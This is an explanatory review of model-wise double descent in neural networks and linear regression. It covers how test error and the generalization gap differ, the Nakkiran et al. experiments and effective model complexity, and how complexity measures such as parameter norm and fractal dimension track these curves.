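# Model-wise double descent and the behaviour of generalization complexity measures

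## Test error, the generalization gap and what a matching pattern would look like

In model-wise double descent, a neural network's error on new data (its test error) falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the network grows, while the data and the training procedure stay the same. The peak tends to sit near the size at which the network first fits all of its training examples. Researchers have also proposed dozens of complexity measures, which are numbers meant to indicate how well a trained network will do on new data. An obvious way to check such a measure is to see whether it rises and falls with double descent. The measure can be compared with either test error or the gap between test error and training error, and those two curves may have different shapes.

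### The terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes them gradually until the network's predictions match the labels on a fixed set of examples. CIFAR-10, an image dataset common in this field, has ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among unseen examples from the same source. Some papers instead use average loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers more heavily.

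The generalization gap is test error minus training error, so test error equals training error plus the gap. Hardt and Recht (2021) call this identity "tautological, yet important" in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, because models can usually be trained to near-zero training error, leaving only the gap to worry about. When a paper reports accuracy, the same quantity is training accuracy minus test accuracy, called the accuracy gap.

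Experimenters usually vary a network's size by changing its width, the number of units or filters in each layer. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained a five-layer image network at 13 widths from 1 to 64, with eight seeds at each width. A seed is one training run with its own random starting point and data order. The interpolation threshold is the width at which training error first reaches about zero. The critical region is the range of sizes around this threshold where a larger model may do worse, as Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed for modern networks in *Deep Double Descent*.

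*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference for complexity measures. It compares more than 40 of them on over 10,000 trained networks. It defines a complexity measure as a quantity that can depend on the trained model, the optimizer and the training data, but not on held-out data. Lower complexity should often go with a smaller generalization gap, so a measure is meant to track the gap rather than test error.

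### The U-shaped curve and the second descent

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases. A very small model cannot capture the structure in the data, so it does badly on both training and test examples. A larger model does better on both. Past some size, the extra capacity goes into fitting chance patterns in the training sample, and test error rises while training error keeps falling.

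In double descent, test error follows the U-shaped curve until the interpolation threshold, where it stops climbing and falls a second time, often below the bottom of the U. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018; journal version 2019).

Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces observations of double descent back to about three decades before their work. Hardt and Recht note that test error often simply falls across the whole range of model sizes instead, and sometimes has several bumps. The theory is well developed for linear models and a few related models, but a complete account for deep networks "remains elusive", according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

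The term "generalization error" has two meanings in this literature. Wilson's paper uses it to mean test error, and defines double descent as that error falling, rising and falling again. Hardt and Recht list it as another name for the generalization gap. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025), which derives a bound on the gap, describes double descent as the gap first increasing and then decreasing, with no initial fall. The two descriptions of double descent can both be true of the same set of networks, because one is about test error and the other is about the gap.

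### Where the two curves part

Between two neighbouring widths, the change in the generalization gap equals the change in test error minus the change in training error. If both errors fall as the network widens but training error falls faster, test error improves while the gap grows. The two curves can therefore move in opposite directions below the interpolation threshold. Above it, training error is zero, so the gap equals test error.

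Invented figures for six networks of increasing width make this concrete:

| Width (invented) | Training error | Test error | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

As width increases, test error falls, rises and falls again, while the generalization gap rises until the threshold at width 4 and then falls. The two curves move in opposite directions only in the first step, up to width 2, where test error drops by 0.10 and training error by 0.20, so the gap rises by 0.10.

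Test error can also fall while the generalization gap grows in real experiments, though the example available is weak and provides little evidence about double descent. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained image networks of six widths on CIFAR-10, with five seeds each. Between 8 and 16 channels, mean test error fell from 72.4% to 43.9%, but the gap rose from 18.2 to 34.6 percentage points because training error fell further, from 54.2% to 9.3%. Test accuracy at 8 channels had a standard deviation of 17.5 points across seeds, so the peak in test error there may be due to one or two bad runs. Johannsen places the interpolation threshold at 8 channels, which is hard to accept because training accuracy there is only 45.8%. By the definition above, the threshold is at 32 channels.

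The gap does not have to rise everywhere below the threshold. In Johannsen's other experiment, on MNIST handwritten digits, widening a network from 8 to 16 units cut training error by 2.8 points and test error by 3.7, so the gap shrank. The gap has a single peak when training error falls faster than test error during the first descent, which is common but not guaranteed.

*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) also splits test error into two terms. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of networks trained on many different samples, and variance is the amount by which those networks disagree. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a single peak and then fell. Depending on their relative sizes at each width, test error could fall throughout, rise once and then fall, or show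 a full double descent. In the paper's main experiment, on CIFAR-10, it only fell. Bias and variance are not the same as training error and the generalization gap, but in either sum one term can have a peak when test error has none.

Label noise adds a trap. Experimenters often replace a fixed share of the training labels at random, because this makes the peak more visible, and then have to choose whether to compute test error on clean or on equally noisy labels. Cheng and Spiegel give the conversion. With a share η of labels redrawn at random from K classes,

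noisy test error = (1 − η) × clean test error + η × (K − 1)/K.

With 20% noise and ten classes, the test error on noisy labels is 0.8 times the clean error plus 0.18. The test error curve therefore has the same shape with clean or noisy test labels, but the generalization gap can behave differently. A network that predicted every true class correctly would have a training error of 0.18 on the noisy labels and a clean test error of zero, so its gap would be −0.18. The choice of labels can even change whether the gap rises or falls. If clean test error falls by 0.10 between two widths and training error falls by 0.09, the gap falls by 0.01 on clean test labels and rises by 0.01 on noisy ones. Nakkiran and colleagues use clean test labels in all but their opening figure, so their test errors have to be converted before reading a gap off the curves. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification,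 has no such conversion, as Cheng and Spiegel point out, because its value on noisy labels depends on the probabilities the network assigns to all the classes, not just to the right one.

### Three shapes a measure can have

Suppose someone computes a complexity measure at each of the six widths. Three outcomes matter. The measure may follow test error and go down, up and down. It may follow the gap, rising to the threshold and falling afterwards. Or it may only rise, perhaps levelling off at the end. (A measure on which high values are supposed to be good, such as flatness, has to be turned upside down before the comparison.)

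Checking for a peak at the interpolation threshold rules out measures that only rise with width, but it cannot distinguish a measure that follows test error from one that follows the generalization gap, because both peak at the threshold and fall afterwards. The two differ to the left of the bottom of the U, where networks are too narrow for practical use. A sweep that starts further right therefore cannot distinguish them, and a rank correlation over the whole sweep mixes this range with widths where the two behave alike.

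Under Jiang and colleagues' definition, a complexity measure should track the generalization gap, so where the gap has a single peak, a measure that shows full double descent is wrong at small widths. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) report such a measure in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. They trained an image network at a range of widths and computed two versions of a fractal dimension, a number describing how intricate a path the parameters trace late in training. Neither version correlated correctly with the generalization gap. One correlated with test accuracy instead, and so showed double descent. That version might serve as a proxy for test error, but the theorems that motivated the measure are bounds on the gap.

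### Model complexity and function complexity

The expected shape depends partly on whether the measure describes model complexity or function complexity. Model complexity concerns all the functions a network of a given size could represent, while function complexity concerns the one function that training produced. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, describe model complexity as an upper bound on function complexity. A complex model can still produce a simple function, such as the constant output it gives when every parameter is zero. Their worked example is a curve-fitting method with one setting for how sharply the available curves can bend and another for how heavily large coefficients are penalized. Allowing sharper bends makes the model more complex, while raising the penalty flattens the fitted curve without changing the model's complexity.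 Raising both settings in this example produces a simpler curve from a more complex model.

Some measures of model complexity can level off but never fall as a network gets wider, because each is a maximum or a worst case over a set that grows with width. A wider network can reproduce a narrower one by setting the weights of its extra units to zero, so each family of functions contains the one before it. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way, and adding functions to the family cannot make that number smaller. Cheng and Spiegel prove the same for a quantity from information theory, the smallest worst-case loss in predicting data from an unknown member of the family. A prediction rule that keeps the loss below some level for every member of the larger family also does so for every member of the smaller one, so the smallest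 worst-case loss for the smaller family cannot be higher.

Past the threshold, function complexity can fall because it may behave like a minimum over a growing set. Belkin and colleagues studied models that combine fixed random features, and chose the combination with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients) from all those that fit the training data exactly. If a wider model keeps the old features and adds new ones, every old exact fit is still available, so the smallest norm, measured on a fixed scale, cannot rise. Fitting ten data points with 40 features gave a coefficient norm of about 695; with 4,000 features it was about 159, and the curve was visibly smoother. On 10,000 MNIST digits, the norm peaked at the threshold of 10,000 features and then fell. The norm rises before the threshold because a model with barely enough features must use large coefficients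 to fit every point. For ordinary neural networks, where no rule explicitly selects the smallest norm, Belkin and colleagues only conjecture that the same mechanism operates through the solutions training tends to find.

A more basic problem is that a number determined by the family of functions alone does not depend on the labels, so it cannot reliably follow either error curve. Hardt and Recht describe a network with about 1.6 million parameters that fits CIFAR-10 perfectly and, without explicit regularization, misclassifies about 14% of the test images. A network of that type trained on random labels also reaches zero training error, but its test error is 90%, the same as guessing. The gap grows from 14 points to 90 although the family of functions is the same. Nakkiran and colleagues apply the argument to the peak itself, noting that the VC dimension cannot locate it because more label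 noise moves the peak toward larger networks without changing the VC dimension.

In practice, the line between the two kinds of complexity is less clear than this suggests. Allerbo and Schön present their measure, which is based on how similar a model's internal features are across inputs, as a measure of model complexity. For neural networks, they compute it from features that change during training, and in their CIFAR-10 experiment it eventually decreased as the network grew. The guarantee that a measure can only rise applies to quantities defined over a whole nested family, whatever they are called.

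## The experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues and their effective model complexity

Belkin and colleagues had demonstrated double descent in random-feature models, random forests and small neural networks. Nakkiran and colleagues, from Harvard University and OpenAI, looked for it in the larger networks that practitioners use for images and translation, and found it in most of the settings they tried. Several later papers on complexity measures use the same networks and training recipes.

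### Networks, data and training

The experiments use three families of network. The first is ResNet18, an 18-layer image network with shortcut connections that let a signal skip layers. Its four groups of layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and k = 64 gives the standard version. The second is a plain five-layer convolutional network (CNN), with four convolutional layers of k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters and a final layer that outputs the class. At k = 64 it has 1,558,026 parameters and can exceed 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The third is the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, used here with six layers for translation. Its size depends on the embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each word or word fragment.

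The image data are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The translation data are 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks and 200,000 English–French pairs from a larger collection.

Nakkiran and colleagues wanted network size, rather than training time, to limit how closely each network fit its training data, so they trained for a very long time. The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Most of the CNNs trained for 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or about 1,280 epochs at 128 images per step. The Transformers trained for 80,000 steps. Unless they state otherwise, the researchers used no dropout or weight decay, two common ways of discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely.

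Nakkiran and colleagues added label noise by giving each training image, with probability p, a label chosen uniformly from the incorrect classes. They drew these wrong labels once and kept them for the whole run. Some experiments also used data augmentation, which shows the network randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image. All copies of a mislabelled image carried the same wrong label.

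### Where the peak appeared

Nakkiran and colleagues list their results by setting in a summary table. The main entries are these:

| Data | Network and optimizer | Label noise | Double descent across model sizes | Double descent during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 0% | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | 0% | No | No |
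| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, Adam | 0% | Yes | Not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 0% | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN, SGD | 0% | Yes | No |
| Translation | Transformer, Adam | 0% | Yes | No |

On CIFAR-10 without label noise, the ResNets' test error levels off around the interpolation threshold and then falls again. Adding label noise turns this plateau into a peak. The peak appears without added noise for ResNets and CNNs on CIFAR-100, and for the translation models. Nakkiran and colleagues also found a prominent peak without label noise in adversarial training, where the network learns from images altered to mislead it and is tested on images altered in the same way.

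Label noise is therefore not necessary for the effect, but Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post about the work that without added noise the peak is "much smaller and easy to miss". The CNN rows for clean CIFAR-10 show that the effect can also depend on the training recipe, since the same network shows double descent with Adam but not with SGD. Nakkiran and colleagues do not separate the effect of the optimizer from that of training length, and the Adam runs, at 4,000 epochs, had about three times as many steps as the SGD runs.

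A small replication gives a rough idea of where the peak falls. *Reproducing deep double descent*, an undated blog post by a programmer new to machine learning, reports results for ResNet18s at seven widths from 1 to 64. With no label noise, there was no peak. With 10% noise, widths 8 and 16 did worse than width 4, while widths 32 and 64 did better than all three. With 20% noise, width 8 did worse than even width 2. This is weak evidence on its own, but the pattern agrees with the original results.

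### Training error, test error and gap in the opening figure

The opening figure of the 2019 paper is the best place to look for the generalization gap, because it is the only figure that shows both training and test error measured on noisy labels. It covers ResNet18s trained with 15% label noise, with five runs at each width. Nakkiran and colleagues do not plot the gap, but it is the vertical distance between the training and test curves.

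As the networks widen, training error falls to about zero. Test error falls, rises to a peak near the width where training error reaches zero, and then falls again up to the standard width of 64. Because training error is still shrinking while test error rises, the gap between them must grow faster than test error and cannot peak before it. If test error peaks slightly before the network fits all the training data, the gap may peak at a slightly larger width, as the remaining training error disappears. A measure that follows the gap therefore need not peak at exactly the same width as test error.

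The height of the curve needs some care. Since a wrong label here is always one of the nine incorrect classes, the conversion between clean and noisy test error differs slightly from the one Cheng and Spiegel use:

noisy test error = p + (1 − pK/(K − 1)) × clean test error.

With p = 0.15 and K = 10 classes, this is 0.15 plus about 0.83 times the clean error. A network that misclassifies 12% of clean test images appears in the figure at 25%, and a perfect one would appear at 15%. Past the threshold, training error is zero, so the mislabelled test images keep the gap in this figure at 15 percentage points or more, however well the network learned.

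### Moving the threshold

A peak at one width in one setting might have many causes. Nakkiran and colleagues make a stronger case by varying how hard the training data are to fit and checking whether the peak moves.

Nakkiran and colleagues use label noise, data augmentation and additional training examples, each of which makes it harder to reach zero training error. A wrong label follows no pattern, so the network has to memorize it. Augmentation replaces each image with variants that must all get the same answer, and additional examples give the network more to fit. All three changes move the interpolation threshold to wider networks, and the peak in test error moves with it. Changing the optimizer can also shift both.

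The same match appears when they plot test error against both width and training time. High test error forms a ridge along the line where training error first gets close to zero. In a simpler model, with fixed random features and a trained output layer, the peak also follows the threshold, which is known in advance because it lies where the number of features equals the number of training examples.

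These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that the peak occurs at a fixed number of parameters, since the same network can be on either side of it. But Nakkiran and colleagues judge the match between the peak and the threshold from plots, and they do not report how many widths separate the two in each case. They mention repeated runs for only a few of their figures. The evidence is good enough to show that the peak and the threshold move together, but it is weaker on whether they coincide exactly.

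A wide network trained on noisy labels can show double descent within a single training run. Its test error falls, rises around the time the network begins to fit the whole training set, and then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues call this epoch-wise double descent. For a medium-sized network that only just fits the data by the end of training, test error falls and then rises, so stopping early would have given a better result. For a small network, test error keeps falling. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reproduces the epoch-wise effect using a ResNet18 and the same 4,000 epochs of Adam. In the 2019 summary table, epoch-wise double descent never occurs without label noise, so it seems more fragile than the effect across model sizes.

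More training data lowers the curve of test error against model size, but also shifts its peak toward larger models. The two effects cancel at some sizes. For example, over a range of sizes, training CNNs on four times as many CIFAR-10 images brings no improvement. In translation, the shift can outweigh the lowering, and some Transformers trained on 18,000 sentence pairs did worse than the same models trained on 4,000.

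### Effective model complexity

Width, training time and the amount of data all seem to matter through one thing, namely whether the network can just about fit its training set. Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a quantity. They take a training procedure T, which includes the architecture, the optimizer and the number of steps, and define its effective model complexity (EMC) as

EMC(T) = the largest n for which the average training error of T on n random examples is at most ε.

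The average is over fresh training sets drawn from the same source, including its label noise, and ε is a small tolerance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a procedure averages 2% training error on 10,000 images, 9% on 20,000 and 25% on 40,000. With a tolerance of 10%, its EMC is at least 20,000 and below 40,000, if training error keeps rising with the number of images. Training the network for longer would raise the EMC, and mislabelling some of the images would lower it.

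The generalized double descent hypothesis then compares the EMC with n, the number of examples actually used for training. It applies to any "natural" data distribution and any training procedure based on neural networks, and it has three parts:

- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, any change to the procedure that raises its EMC will lower test error.
- If the EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any such change will also lower test error.
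- If the EMC is about equal to n, such a change may lower test error or raise it.

The classical rise in test error therefore has to happen inside the critical region described by the last part of the hypothesis. Widening a network or training it for longer can move it across that region. Relaxing weight decay should do the same, and Nakkiran and colleagues report preliminary results consistent with this, with some instability in training.

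Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis is informal. They have no principled way of choosing ε and use 0.1 as a heuristic. They do not formally define "sufficiently smaller" and "sufficiently larger", and they do not fully understand how the width of the critical region depends on the data and the training procedure.

These gaps make the hypothesis hard to test. Its last part, on the critical region, allows any outcome, so no result could refute that part. Since nobody has specified how wide the region is, a surprising rise in test error at some distance from the threshold could always be attributed to a wide critical region. Only results far from the threshold could refute the hypothesis, and how far they must be is unspecified.

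The tolerance of 0.1 is also looser than "fits the training data" suggests. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a network that gets every correctly labelled image right and learns none of the wrong labels has 20% training error. To reach 10%, it must memorize at least half of the wrong labels. The supposed centre of the critical region can therefore lie well below the width at which training error reaches zero.

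Effective model complexity (EMC) works as a horizontal axis for locating the peak in test error, unlike complexity measures that should rise and fall with the generalization gap. A network's EMC is expected to keep increasing as the network gets wider or trains for longer, and test error peaks roughly where the EMC passes n. Plotted against width, the EMC would have the third of the shapes described earlier, the one that only rises. A rank correlation with test error would make it look like a poor measure, but this would be an unfair test, because the EMC is meant to predict where the peak is and doesn't estimate how high test error will be on either side.

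The EMC also differs from the measures that Jiang and colleagues compare because it describes a whole training procedure, while each of those measures is computed from one trained network and its data. Measuring the EMC directly would require training on many samples of different sizes. In practice, an experimenter with a fixed training set of n examples only needs to know whether the EMC is above or below n, which they can check by seeing whether the training error is below the tolerance.

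### Why there should be a peak

Nakkiran and colleagues offer what they call an informal intuition for why the peak occurs. At the threshold, effectively only one setting of the network fits the training data. If some labels are wrong, fitting them distorts the function even on inputs unrelated to the mislabelled examples. A much wider network has many solutions that fit equally well, including some that fit the wrong labels locally without distorting the rest of the function. SGD tends to find one of these, for reasons that Nakkiran and colleagues say "we don't yet understand".

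*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes the first half of this geometrically. Below the threshold, no setting of the parameters gives zero training error, and at the threshold, the set of exact solutions first appears, as a thin, low-dimensional surface.

The blog post illustrates the idea by fitting polynomials to noisy samples from a cubic curve. A polynomial with barely enough terms to pass through every point swings wildly between them, while one of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, passes through every point and stays close to the true curve. A reader pointed out in the comments that this depends on how the basic polynomials are scaled. In the original scaling, gradient descent favours low-degree terms. With all the terms scaled to equal size, the degree-1,000 polynomial overfits too. The authors tried this and agreed, but noted that the larger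 polynomial still gives a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes at the data points, whereas the barely sufficient one is inaccurate everywhere. The second descent therefore depends on which of the many exact fits the training procedure selects, and extra parameters alone do not guarantee it.

Nakkiran and colleagues also do not think that label noise is essential to the mechanism. They see it as a stand-in for misspecification, a mismatch between the true pattern and the functions the network can easily represent. They imagine replacing the noise with a deterministic scrambling of labels that looks random to the network. The best possible classifier could undo the scrambling and do as well as before, but the network would behave exactly as it does with real noise. This would explain why CIFAR-100, a harder task, has a peak with clean labels.

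Nakkiran and colleagues tested this intuition with ensembles. If the solution at the threshold is very sensitive to the particular noise it received, several networks trained separately should make different mistakes, and combining them should help most at the threshold. They trained five ResNet18s at each width with 15% label noise and combined their predictions on each test image by vote. Voting helped most around the critical region.

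This fits the intuition, but each network in the vote had its own random draw of wrong labels as well as its own starting point, so the result does not separate sensitivity to label noise from sensitivity to the randomness of training. Cheng and Spiegel come closer to separating them. In their CNN experiments, every network at every width had the same wrong labels, and only the starting point and the order of the data varied. Single networks still showed a peak with 20% noise. When they averaged the predicted probabilities of 32 or 64 networks, the peak disappeared and test error fell steadily with width. An approximate Bayesian ensemble also removed the pronounced peak, though from the cross-entropy loss. Much of the peak must then come from differences between training runs on identical data. The idea of a single solution at the threshold is too simple if taken literally, because it would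 require different runs to arrive at the same network.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, looked for the peak in the network's internal features. They trained ResNet18s over a 32-fold range of widths on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise, using three seeds each, and again found a hump in test error near the threshold. They then took the features from the last hidden layer and classified held-out images by their nearest neighbours among the training images, bypassing the network's output layer. This classifier's error fell steadily as the networks got wider, but the rate at which it disagreed with the network peaked sharply near the threshold. On their reading, the features are already good at the critical width, and the output layer uses them poorly.

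Göring and colleagues overstate this attractive explanation when they call the test error curve the sum of these two terms. The terms come from an upper bound on test error that also includes a term for the stability of training, which they did not analyze in this experiment. The disagreement rate is still interesting here because it has a single peak and needs no test labels. However, it needs held-out images, which puts it outside the usual definition of a complexity measure.

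### How often it happens in practice

The effect is now easy to reproduce in settings like the original one. It appeared in the replications above and in the width sweep that Tan and colleagues used for their fractal-dimension results. Researchers disagree more about whether it matters in other settings.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, describe double descent as an edge case that is rarely a problem in practice. They argue that it should not appear under appropriate regularization, including early stopping, and suggest that this is why studies of how performance scales with size in language models and vision transformers generally do not report it.

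Nakkiran and colleagues had already conceded that many of their effects disappear if training stops at the best moment. Under their hypothesis, this happens because a network that stops before it fits its training data never reaches an EMC of n, so it stays in the region where larger models perform better. The same reasoning would apply to a scaling study in which no model comes close to fitting its data.

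There are exceptions in the 2019 results, though. ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels show double descent even with the best possible stopping time at every width, and the summary table also records it for CNNs trained with weight decay on noisy CIFAR-10. Some regularization is evidently not always enough, so the argument depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate". The sceptics still seem to be right about large language models, and nothing in the 2019 experiments, the largest of which used a standard ResNet18 or a modest translation model, contradicts them.

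Jeffares and van der Schaar think double descent is useful as an extreme case for testing broad theories, but that studying it as a puzzle for its own sake is a poor use of effort. Checking complexity measures against it is arguably a way of testing broad theories. A measure that fails this test has failed in a setting chosen to be difficult, so the failure may or may not be strong evidence about the measure's value in ordinary training.

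Small networks trained on easy data often show no peak in test error. Johannsen trained networks of eight widths on 10,000 clean MNIST digits. Test error fell from 10.3% at width 8 to 4.6% at width 32, where training accuracy reached 100%, and then to about 3% for the widest networks. The gap between training and test error also fell, from 7.4 points to about 3. Test error descended only once, though Johannsen calls the result consistent with double descent. The narrowest network already classified 97.1% of its training images correctly, so the sweep began close to the threshold and could not have shown much of a first descent. It did cross the threshold, however, and there was no peak there. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) also describes only a steady fall in test error beyond the threshold, in a similar MNIST experiment with 2 to 10,000 hidden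 units.

Johannsen's CIFAR-10 sweep is more useful for telling test error and the gap apart. These are the averages, in percentage points:

| Channels | Training error | Test error | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 18.2 |
| 16 | 9.3 | 43.9 | 34.6 |
| 32 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 30.3 | 30.2 |
| 96 | 0.1 | 28.0 | 27.9 |

Test error falls as the number of channels increases, apart from the unreliable result at 8 channels. The generalization gap still rises steeply and then declines. It is highest at 16 and 32 channels, where the networks become able to fit their training data. A complexity measure that peaked at this threshold in this sweep would match the gap, because test error has no peak there.

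The 32-channel network in this sweep reaches 65.8% test accuracy, but elsewhere in the same paper a network of the same size, also trained on CIFAR-10, reaches about 85%. Johannsen does not explain the difference. Some part of the setup must have changed between the two experiments, so these numbers should be read with caution.

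## Linear regression, where every curve can be calculated

Linear regression has the same kind of peak as the networks above. In the simplest case, short formulas give the training error, the test error and the size of the parameters for any number of features. Researchers can therefore check a complexity measure against exact curves instead of noisy results from a few training runs.

### The minimum-norm solution

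Suppose there are n training examples, each with p numerical features and a numerical label. The model predicts the label as a weighted sum of the features, so it has p coefficients. The true labels are also a weighted sum of the features, plus random noise with variance s². The squared true coefficients sum to r², the signal strength. Least squares chooses coefficients that minimize the average squared error on the training examples.

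When p is smaller than n, there is normally one best set of coefficients, and it cannot fit noisy labels exactly. When p equals n, exactly one set fits every example. When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets do, so the procedure needs a rule for choosing one. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

Gradient descent finds this solution without any explicit penalty, as long as all the coefficients start at zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that each step adds a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so the coefficients stay in the space those vectors span. The only exact fit in that space is the one with the smallest norm.

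### Why the error explodes at the threshold

The interpolation threshold is therefore at p = n. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the peak there through the data matrix, which has one row per example and one column per feature. The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly it stretches different directions. Solving for the coefficients undoes this stretching by dividing each component of the labels, including the noise, by the corresponding singular value. Near p = n some singular values are close to zero, so the solution greatly amplifies the noise in those directions. For example, a singular value of 0.01 multiplies the noise by 100.

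To see why, suppose the features are isotropic, meaning they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, here 1. Take 100 examples with independent Gaussian features. Each example is a vector with a squared length of about p, the number of features. The part of it that lies outside the space spanned by the other 99 examples has a squared length of about 101 with 200 features, about 11 with 110, and only about 1 with 100.

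The length of this part matters because the other 99 examples already determine the prediction for everything inside their span. If that prediction is wrong for the last example, perhaps because its label is noisy, the model can only correct it through the part outside that span, and the shorter that part is, the larger the coefficients must be. Nakkiran gives a simplified case with 1,000 features and 999 perfectly spread-out examples, where every singular value is 1,000. Adding one random example produces a singular value below about 0.7.

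The same reasoning gives the size of the peak. Let g = p/n. Above the threshold, each example contributes s² divided by the squared length of its part outside the span of the others, and the variance is the sum of these contributions. For large samples that squared length is about p − n, so the variance is about s²n/(p − n), or s²/(g − 1). Below the threshold, the same argument applies to the p columns of the matrix, and the variance is about s²p/(n − p), or s²g/(1 − g). Both expressions grow without bound as g approaches 1. As p grows past n, more of each example lies outside the others' span, so fitting the noise takes smaller coefficients and the variance shrinks.

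*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) derives the expected test error exactly for Gaussian features and finite samples. This error is infinite when p is n − 1, n or n + 1, because the part outside the span is occasionally almost zero. Any single fit still has a finite error, so an experiment will show a tall, erratic peak.

Above the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is also biased, because the training examples span only n of the p dimensions and the solution is zero outside that span. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a random n-dimensional subspace captures on average a share n/p of the squared length of any fixed vector. The solution therefore misses on average a share 1 − n/p, or 1 − 1/g, of the signal.

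### The formulas and a worked example

Excess test error is the average squared error on new examples minus s², the part that no model could avoid. For isotropic features and large samples, the formulas are:

| Quantity | Below the threshold (g < 1) | Above the threshold (g > 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | s²(1 − g) | 0 |
| Excess test error | s²g/(1 − g) | r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) |
| Expected squared parameter norm | r² + s²g/(1 − g) | r²/g + s²/(g − 1) |

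Hastie and colleagues give the last two rows as limits when n and p grow together at a fixed ratio. The training error below the threshold follows from a standard argument. The noise has n independent directions and the p coefficients can fit p of them, so a share 1 − g of them remains as error.

The values below use r² = 4 and s² = 1. The generalization gap is the excess test error plus s², minus the training error.

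| g | Training error | Excess test error | Generalization gap | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9.9 | 13 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 10.36 | 11.36 | 13.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.71 | 4.71 | 0.51 |

Test error, the gap and the norm all peak at the threshold, so the norm would pass a test that only checks whether a complexity measure peaks there. Past g = 2, however, the error rises again while the norm keeps falling. Between g = 2 and g = 10, the norm drops to about a sixth of its value and the excess error grows by almost a quarter. As g increases further, the excess error approaches 4, the value for a model that always predicts zero. Hastie and colleagues place the point where the error starts to rise again at g = r/(r − s), which is 2 here. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal, there is no such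 point, and the error keeps falling towards r².

The formulas also explain how more data can hurt, as it did for some of the translation models in the previous section. Adding examples with p fixed lowers g, which can push an overparameterized model back towards the threshold. Nakkiran uses 1,000 features, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The excess error is about 0.51 with 500 examples and 0.19 with 900, but it climbs to about 1.0 with 990. It falls to 0.1 with 1,100.

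### Parameter norm as a complexity measure

Past g = 2, the norm stops tracking the excess error because the two depend on the signal in opposite ways. Noise adds the same amount to both. The part of the signal that the model captures, r²/g, adds to the norm, while the part it misses, r²(1 − 1/g), adds to the error. At large g, the norm is small mainly because the model has captured very little of the signal.

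Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, use this split to write test error directly as a function of the norm. With N for the expected squared norm, their result for isotropic features is

excess test error = N − r² below the threshold,

excess test error = √[(N − r² + s²)² + 4r²s²] − s² above it.

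Below the threshold, then, the norm and the test error differ only by a constant. Above it, the test error falls as the norm increases to N = r² − s², and rises with the norm after that. In the worked example, the turning point is at a norm of 3, which occurs at g = 2.

The norm alone also doesn't determine the error. A squared norm of 5 corresponds to an excess error of 1 below the threshold and about 3.47 above it. For isotropic linear regression, the paper's formula gives the overparameterized model the higher test error at every norm that occurs on both sides of the threshold. This conflicts with the same paper's general claim that, of two models with equal norms, the overparameterized one consistently has the lower test error.

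The claim fits their random-feature models better, where the target stays the same as the number of features grows. Wang and colleagues show that past the threshold, test error is linear in the squared norm with a positive slope, so the two fall together. The norm is therefore a good measure in this model over the range where it failed in isotropic regression.

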